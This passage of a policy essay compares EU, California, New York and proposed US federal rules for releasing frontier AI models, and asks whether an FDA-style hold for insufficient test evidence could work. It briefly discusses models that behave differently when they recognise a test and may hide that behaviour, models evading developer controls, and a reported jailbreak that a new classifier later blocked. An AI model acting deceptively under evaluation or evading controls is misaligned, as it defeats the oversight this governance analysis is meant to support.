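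Signatories to the Code also promise to release a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty. The Code mentions, as one source of uncertainty, that testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. A developer with weak evidence should therefore need a bigger margin, much as FDA's guidance on first doses raises the safety factor when animal studies leave doubts.

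But the developer decides whether its margin is big enough. It has to give the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model, and the Office doesn't have to approve it. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version with its main justification right away. People could then be using the model for three weeks before the Office sees the full test results.

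If the report contains too little information, the AI Office can use its powers under Articles 91 and 92, but the Code doesn't add a power to stop the release.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarizing those assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

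The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework. To impose a fine, the attorney general has to bring a case in court. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.0025% of that.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum amount of testing. If a developer's framework calls for only a few weak tests, an honest summary of them can satisfy the law. A developer could commit in its framework not to release a model without certain results. If it released the model anyway, California could fine it for breaking the framework but couldn't use the statute to block the release. The developer could also change the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. So SB 53 wouldn't have stopped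 Anthropic from replacing its old rule about models it couldn't show to be safe.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Missing evidence alone wouldn't have triggered that ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers. The amended act follows California's approach and drops the ban. It also adds an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

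Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Voluntary reviews by the federal government

The federal government has mostly relied on agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the government's AI safety institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The agreements let CAISI test models but don't make release conditional on the results.

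In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). This looks a little like the IND process, but the review is voluntary, and the order doesn't give the government authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). So a developer may release its model even if the reviewers think the evidence is inadequate.

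The White House followed this in September with another executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On December 3, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord. One goal is for the companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which calls the accord "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.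 An auditor might well find that important tests are missing, but the accord wouldn't make that finding a legal ground for delay.

In practice the government may have more influence than these texts give it. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the review was "truly voluntary after all" among the open questions. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. If that's right, officials can already delay a model informally, perhaps because they want more evidence. But a developer facing an informal delay isn't guaranteed written reasons or a deadline for the government's reply, both of which a drug sponsor gets after a hold.

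A mandatory review wouldn't by itself create a release hold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) criticized a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release but wouldn't let it block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. A trial under an IND can also begin if FDA doesn't act in time, but FDA can stop it with a hold.

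### Bills that require danger

Several proposals in Congress would let the government stop a model only if it had evidence of danger.

The clearest example is a draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of the confidential text. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would examine the developer and its models, and would have to report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

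If poor tests kept an evaluator from reaching a conclusion, the evaluator wouldn't have found an imminent risk, so the government couldn't block the model on that basis under Anthropic's draft bill. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy had the opposite default, requiring the company to add safeguards when it couldn't rule out a danger. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson called the company's proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

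A bipartisan bill from July, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, is aimed at emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain situations. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

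The FRONTIER Act probably belongs in this group too. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, led the July version with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on that version, lists transparency requirements, independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency authority, and calls it "a visibility bill at heart". Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

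According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill would rely on independent organizations to evaluate models and would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous ones. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would struggle to argue that a file lacked required evidence and would probably need to point to a danger.

### Bills that could reach missing evidence

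The SAFE AI Act could go further, depending on how the government used it. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the discussion draft on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

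Suppose one of those standards required ten attempts at a hacking test, with set amounts of time and computing power. A developer that made only three attempts would fail the standard even if all three went well, and the government would have grounds to act without evidence of danger. If the standards covered only results, such as a maximum score on the test, the government would find it harder to act on a missing score.

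The sponsors have described putting the burden of proof on developers and, in emergencies, on the government. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy argued that companies should have to show "they've done their homework" before wide use, and Jacobs described the emergency authority as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model that looked dangerous but would have little basis for stopping one just because the evidence about it was incomplete.

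Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the evaluations. An ordinary licensing system needs no special rule about missing evidence, because an applicant that hasn't provided enough evidence doesn't get a license. The FDA approves drugs for sale this way.

If a company automatically received a license when the regulator missed a deadline, as drug companies could in Frances Kelsey's day, the regulator's power would be closer to a clinical hold.

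The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an older bill, links evidence to release most directly. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the information the program needs, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting these obligations. ObjectSecurity, a security company, notes that violations would cost at least $1 million per day.

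A developer that withheld test results the department had requested would have to keep its model off the market, and the department wouldn't need to show that the model was dangerous. But a developer that took part in every test and sent everything it had could release its model, even if the results left officials with no idea how risky it was. The deployment ban depends on the developer's participation and doesn't require the model to pass, although Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the bill as keeping models off the market until they meet its safety criteria.

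The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* points out that the plan could include licensing, so Congress might later require AI systems to pass the evaluation.

None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors of any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to introduce it again.

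The table compares the main texts as they stood in early December 2026. A dash means that Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills doesn't mention that power.

| Text and status | Demand information | Fine for not giving it | Block for shown danger | Block for insufficient evidence | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; powers in force since August 2026 | Yes | Yes, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes | Unclear | Developer must document its risk assessment; Commission must justify a restriction |
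| EU Code of Practice; voluntary | Yes, through the model report | Only under the Act | Only under the Act | No separate power | Developer, but it judges its own case |
| California's SB 53; in force | Yes, specified documents | Yes, up to $1 million per violation | No | No | State must prove a violation |
| New York's RAISE Act; due January 1, 2027 | Yes, specified documents | Yes, up to $1 million, then $3 million | No | No | State must prove a violation |
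| June 2026 executive order and September accord; voluntary | By agreement | No | No | No | No legal burden on either side |
| Revised FRONTIER Act; proposed | Yes, through independent evaluations | – | Yes | Probably not | Mostly the government |
| SAFE AI Act; discussion draft | Yes, through government evaluators | Civil penalties for violations | Yes | Possibly, if the standards require certain evidence | Developer for meeting standards; government for emergency orders |
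| MONITOR Act; introduced | Yes, through independent evaluations | – | Yes | Probably, by withholding approval | Developer |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill; introduced in 2025 | Yes | Yes, at least $1 million per day | No | Only if the developer doesn't cooperate | Developer must cooperate but needn't prove safety |

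## Whether an AI release hold could rest on incomplete evidence

A legislature could copy FDA's insufficient-information ground into an AI law in one sentence, but whether it should is part of a longer argument about an "FDA for AI". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) was an early study of what AI regulators could learn from FDA. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, wanted new models released only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

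Hassett was describing approval, which is a stronger power than a hold. A drug study can start after 30 days unless FDA objects, and the sponsor only has to give FDA enough information to judge the risk. Many objections to an FDA for AI are much weaker when applied to a hold, though one or two are stronger.

Releasing a model, however, can put far more people at risk than starting a Phase 1 trial. Investigators give a new drug to a few dozen people who have agreed to take it, while a popular model can reach hundreds of millions and can hurt people who never used it or agreed to the risk. That's a reason to want better evidence before a release than before a small trial.

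The argument for copying the ground depends on six premises:

1. Somebody can write a list of the evidence that developers must file.
2. Developers can produce that evidence in a reasonable time.
3. A regulator can judge it within a fixed window.
4. A developer can cure the hold.
5. The delay is worth its cost.
6. Courts would uphold the hold.

### A hold clause and a letter

Suppose Congress requires developers to file a notice 30 days before they release a frontier model. Section 4 of this invented law lists the test evidence that the notice must contain, and section 5 has a hold clause modelled on 21 CFR 312.42(b)(1)(iv):

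> The agency may delay or limit a release if it finds that the notice does not contain sufficient information required under section 4 to assess the risks to the public.

Without the words "required under section 4", the agency could hold a model because it had just decided it wanted another test.

A developer files its notice on March 1 and plans to release its model on March 31. Section 4 calls for a test of whether the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer ran this test in January, and the model was no more help than a search engine. In February, the developer trained the model for another month, partly on biology papers, but didn't repeat the test.

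On March 13 a reviewer notices that the version numbers don't match and asks about it. The developer doesn't expect the result to change but agrees to rerun the test, which takes three weeks. That's too late for March 31, so on March 29 the agency sends this letter:

> We are delaying the release of your model under section 5. Your notice describes a biological-weapons test of the January version, but you plan to release the February version, which you trained further on biology papers. We therefore cannot assess whether the February version would help someone make such a weapon. We have not found that it would. You can cure the hold by sending us either the results of the same test on the February version, with at least as many attempts and as much time for each, or evidence that the February training could not have changed the result. We will answer within 14 days. We would also like to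 see your hacking results broken down by task, but that request is not part of the hold.

The developer sends the new results on April 5. If they look like January's, the developer can release the model by April 19, at most 19 days late. If they show that the February version is good at planning biological attacks, the developer has still supplied what the agency requested in its letter. The agency would then need a different ground to keep the model off the market, because the problem would be a known danger rather than missing information.

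This hold is easy to defend, because a month of extra training on biology could well change the answer. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a detailed plan for approving AI models the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. It would go further and have developers repeat a large sample of all their tests after any such change. The agency could have avoided the hold by reading faster, because if it had asked about the version numbers on March 4, the results would have arrived by March 25.

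### Who has to prove what

In Salvador's plan, the developer carries the whole burden. The regulator writes a list of requirements for each model, the developer plans experiments to meet each one, and nobody may deploy the model until the regulator agrees that it meets them all. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which also starts from aviation, argues that the company deploying an AI system should keep the burden after certification, too. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, would allow a release only when the government can assure the public that the model is "aligned and safe".

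*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes that, after a harm is reported, a developer that keeps its methods closed should have to show that its model did not cause it. A developer that registers its practices with a public authority would instead be judged against a recognized standard. The paper acknowledges that this would slow development, but the proposal does not depend on holding a model before release. It might work well for harms that money can repair. It is a poor answer to a biological attack, because the damages could exceed what any company can pay and compensation cannot undo deaths.

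A hold clause divides the burden between the agency and the developer. The agency has to find a specific gap in the evidence within 30 days, and if it doesn't, the release goes ahead. The developer has to do more only after the agency finds a gap.

That weakens some of the criticism. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a commentary on Hassett's remark, asks what "proven safe" would mean, who would define it and how long the proof would take. Those are good questions about Hassett's remark, but they apply less to a letter that requests one test result.

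### Whether anyone can write the list

Salvador wants every requirement to be demonstrable, meaning that a reliable test for it exists or soon will. Each should also be specific, like the aviation rule that emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The list should be comprehensive enough that a model that meets every requirement is ready to deploy.

Salvador thinks that writing such a list may be the most serious problem for the whole plan. Aviation regulators have learned from decades of crashes, but frontier AI is only a few years old, and nobody knows which dangers are missing from the list. Some dangers might also appear only in combination, and testing items one at a time could miss them.

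In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) make the related objection that AI fits badly with "the world of large samples and well-defined risks" in which approval works (quoted in Salvador). They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the mistake of assuming that no future harm will be much worse than those already seen.

These are stronger objections to approval than to a hold. A regulator that approves a product tells the public it's ready. A hold clause only needs to list the information reviewers need to judge the risks they already know about. The standard studies for a first human trial aren't comprehensive either. They didn't predict the reaction to TGN1412 that put six men in intensive care. FDA also reviews such trials with small samples, relying on tests in animals such as rats and dogs and a safety factor of 10.

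An agency could write a usable list of required tests today. It might require testing whether the final version of a model can hack or help with biological weapons, with a minimum number of attempts. The agency wouldn't have to settle how much risk is acceptable. That helps, because *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question how to get developers to apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently.

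Keeping the list current is harder. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and two OpenAI models then beat it in every completed run. Mark and Scher warn that federal administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. The agency could put the details in guidance, which is easier to change, but then it would have to defend each demand on its merits, as FDA did against Vanda.

Salvador suggests leaning towards broad principles while regulators lack experience, and warns that very specific requirements can create an "illusion of safety assurance". But under broad principles, a developer can't tell in advance what evidence will be enough, and the agency can always ask for more. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* recommends that whoever writes an AI governance document specify, when writing it, which evidence will show compliance and what makes it sufficient. This is better advice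 for a hold clause, even if some of the tests soon go out of date.

There's a case for writing even a mediocre list, because people have a reason to build and improve a test that the law requires. Although the AI Now Institute doesn't consider FDA a road map for AI, its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) credits FDA with organizing a whole field of expertise about drugs, and recommends designing AI regulation to produce information as well as safe products. An AI Now memo from earlier that year argues that record-keeping duties would give regulators something to enforce later.

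### Three weeks for the developer, thirty days for the agency

Developers can produce most of this evidence quickly if they plan for it. Training a frontier model takes months, and Salvador would have the developer and the regulator agree on the tests during that time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting even earlier. At first, companies would have to notify the government before a large training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission. The paper argues that companies already assess these risks, so sharing the assessment wouldn't add a significant burden.

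That's plausible for a company that can afford a frontier training run. It's less plausible for a startup or a university lab, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that only big companies can pay for the lawyers and survive the delays. Salvador would subsidize small and new firms and cover only models above a high computing threshold. But as computing gets cheaper, more firms would cross any fixed threshold, so the agency would have to keep adjusting it.

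Late changes to the model are a more awkward problem. If the tests must cover the final version, the developer in the invented case has to stop changing its model at least three weeks before the tests are due, or persuade the agency that a late change doesn't matter.

The agency needs people who understand the tests. Salvador reports that only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, while the FAA has more than 1,400 staff to certify aircraft. But an AI regulator would have only a few models to review at a time, and it could rerun only a sample of the developer's tests. It would also have earlier work to build on. Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that CAISI has, at least nominally, done 40 pre-release evaluations. The voluntary review that Cameron described also allows up to 30 days.

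An agency can easily notice within 30 days that a developer tested the wrong version, but 30 days may be too short to decide whether a long argument about a model's hidden motives is sound. Anthropic published its risk report in August 2026, and METR published its review of the misalignment chapter in October. An agency facing such an argument on day 29 might impose a hold just to get more time.

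### When nobody can supply the missing item

In a variation of this case, the developer has tested whether the final version helps with biological weapons, and the results are fine. But section 4 also requires proof that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test, and the notice includes none. The agency sends the same letter, with this proof listed as the missing item.

The developer can build tests that look more like ordinary use, search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and check how the model behaves when the company's own staff use it. If the model behaves differently, the agency has learned something important. If it doesn't, the agency still can't be sure, because a model that was good at hiding its behavior would have produced the same results. The agency could therefore truthfully answer every response from the developer by saying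 that the information is still insufficient.

If the hold is read literally, then, it never ends. A clause about incomplete files would also stop every new frontier model in the country, because no other frontier developer has this proof either.

In June 2026 the US government used a different legal power to stop two AI models, which raised the same problem. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity with fewer safeguards. Three days later the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

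In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter didn't give specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood that the concern was a jailbreak, for which officials had offered only verbal evidence. It suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and wrote that the same standard, applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning applies to any requirement that no developer can meet.

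The government did have some evidence against Fable 5, because Amazon researchers had reported getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the stop ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. The stop ended with a fix for one known problem, though nobody had shown that Fable 5 couldn't be jailbroken, and Anthropic still thought that was probably impossible.

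In the invented case there's no known problem to fix. The agency could end the hold by deciding that the developer has done everything possible and that the remaining doubt is acceptable. But it would then be judging whether the risk is unreasonable, as FDA does when no study could answer a question, and it should say so and use a ground meant for that judgment.

Better drafting would avoid most of this. FDA's list covers information about the tests sponsors ran, and doesn't require proof that the drug is safe. Section 4 could likewise require the results and transcripts of specified tests that are hard to tell apart from real use. Developers can supply those. Salvador would leave out any requirement that no reliable test can show has been met, because such a requirement is "untenable". If the drafters included one by mistake, a waiver like FDA's, for evidence that no available method can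 produce, would help.

The drawback is that the less anyone understands a danger, the less the clause can do about it. Developers would also have little reason to invent a test that would then go on the list. Someone who thinks a deceptive model could kill millions of people may prefer the endless hold, and Mark and Scher's standard for release seems to require it. That position is coherent, but it amounts to a moratorium on frontier models. Congress should have to vote for it as a moratorium, and an agency shouldn't be able to impose one by finding that a file is incomplete.

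### Keeping a hold from lasting forever

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed but still prefers it to what happened to Fable 5. Under a process set up by Congress, the government would have to publish its reasoning and let companies appeal. With Fable 5, Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and nobody outside knew what would make the model safe enough to release. Anthropic also supports a statutory power to block unsafe models, if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

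Five safeguards come up repeatedly in this debate or in FDA's rules. They work much better in the original case than in the changed one.

| Safeguard | The developer tested the wrong version | Nobody can prove that the model behaves the same when it isn't being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Published list | Tells the developer before March 1 what to file | Helps only if the list leaves out impossible items |
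| Written reasons | Identify the missing result | Let everyone see that no developer could comply |
| Deadline for answering | Gets a decision by April 19 | Gets another refusal every 14 days |
| Limited release | Hardly worth arranging for 19 days | Lets some people use the model while the doubt remains |
| Appeal | Probably slower than redoing the test | Could end the hold, if the court is quick |

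Written reasons for a hold can help a developer supply the missing information only if the developer is allowed to read them. Görgen points out that FDA is a civilian regulator whose decisions companies can challenge in court, whereas a draft executive order from May 2026 would have had the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluate models in secret.

Limited release is the most useful of the five in the changed case. The government tried it in June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), while Fable 5 stayed unavailable for several more days. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) put the number of partners at around 100 organizations. Limited release resembles a partial clinical hold, like the one that let Vanda keep running 12-week trials.

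A limited release would also show how the model behaves in real work, though a model that can tell when people are monitoring it might behave well there too. The main drawback is that somebody has to choose the partners. Londoño already worries about cronyism, and this choice would give officials another opportunity for it.

Appeals would help AI developers less than they help drug companies. Vanda waited almost a year for a ruling. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* estimates that AI models are often released and replaced in 10 to 15 months, so a developer that waited as long as Vanda might win its appeal only after its model was obsolete. Appeals would have to be decided in weeks to be useful.

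None of these safeguards guarantees that a hold ends. A deadline only requires the agency to answer, and under FDA's rules the study stays on hold even if the agency misses the deadline. Congress could add an expiry date. Once a developer had sent everything on the list that anyone could produce, the hold would lapse after, say, 90 days unless the agency found an unreasonable risk. In the changed case, the agency would have those 90 days to decide openly whether the doubt itself makes the release too dangerous.

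### What the delay costs

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opens with beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. FDA first approved one of them, propranolol, three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The article cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays. It argues that delaying a frontier model could do even more harm, because people use these models for tasks ranging from reading medical scans to finding security flaws. It also predicts that officials who fear blame will delay anyway.

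But those delays lasted years. The hold over the biological-weapons test lasts at most 19 days, or roughly 4% to 6% of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months. The hold in the changed case could take up the model's whole life.

Suppose a 19-day delay causes ten deaths, perhaps by slowing medical research, and releasing a model that could really help with biological weapons would cause 10,000 deaths on average. Waiting for the test is worthwhile if it has more than a one in 1,000 chance of revealing such a model. These numbers are invented, but the delay is so short and the possible harm so large that even big changes to the numbers wouldn't change the conclusion.

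A hold prevents less harm if an attacker can use another model, so the agency should count only the harm that this release would add. Nextgov reported that Chinese open-source models were beginning to show cyber abilities similar to those of models from the big American labs. It also quoted a security executive, Danny Jenkins, who complained that the June controls restricted only organizations that needed to test their own systems. The controls also affected the NSA.

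Developers who complain about delay should also have to show what benefits people are missing because of it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that AI policy has concentrated on risk and paid too little attention to how well the systems work. An agency needs to consider both risk and performance to weigh a delay sensibly.

A release hold also does nothing about models that developers are already using internally. *The Conscience Fallacy* cites METR's argument that testing shortly before release is inadequate because risk arises earlier. The invented law would need a separate notice to cover internal use.

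### Whether releasing a model is speech

An American developer could challenge a release hold under the First Amendment, an argument that isn't available to a drug maker facing a clinical hold. If releasing a model is speech, the hold is a prior restraint, a government action that stops speech before it happens, and such restraints are very hard to justify. A court might defer to the agency on whether the test evidence is sufficient, as Judge Bates did in Vanda's case, but that wouldn't settle the constitutional question.

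The courts also haven't decided whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports that the first court to face the issue was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and that the parties then settled. Lyons thinks many chatbot outputs are protected, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the judge's doubts are contrary to law and logic. The Cato Institute argues that AI tools themselves are speech because they represent their developers' views and choices.

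On the other side, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that models have no intentions, so their outputs can't be speech and users have no right to receive them as speech. Salib (2024) also denies that outputs are protected and warns that protecting them would threaten safety laws. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* called the First Amendment objection to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, "quite weak".

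Mark and Scher consider a model's training algorithms, the text people produce with it, and its weights separately. The algorithms are probably protected as speech, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. The text is probably protected as the users' own speech. The weights probably aren't protected, because they are instructions to a machine that nobody reads number by number. This helps the government, since a release mostly consists of giving people the weights or access to them. But a court might still object that blocking a release also prevents speech that people would have produced with the model.

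Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection and plan for it. At that level, a licensing scheme for speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The invented law could meet the first three conditions with its published list, its 30-day window and a fast appeal. The burden of proof is a problem, because the insufficient-information ground exists so that the agency doesn't have to show danger.

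The agency could reply that it does carry a burden, because it must prove that evidence is missing. A city that denies a parade permit because the organizers left half the form blank doesn't have to show that the parade would be violent. In the biological-weapons case, the agency can prove the gap by pointing to two version numbers. A judge might accept this argument, although Mark and Scher don't discuss a hold for missing evidence and no court has ruled on one for an AI model.

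The agency could also argue that its rule is content-neutral, meaning that it doesn't depend on what is said. Courts don't require the same safeguards for content-neutral rules that only regulate the time, place and manner of speech. But a test about instructions for biological weapons is plainly about content. Mark and Scher think a court might therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

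Mark and Scher believe the government could sometimes pass even that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organizations, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think help with biological weapons fits this precedent, but that some judges may find loss of control over AI too abstract.

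That weakens the case for the hold in the changed case. The agency couldn't say what would satisfy it, so it would have no clear standard, and the hold would in practice be a ban. Mark and Scher warn that outright bans come close to the restraints that courts allow only to prevent "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. An agency that imposes a hold because it can't tell whether the model is dangerous can't show that release would cause such damage.
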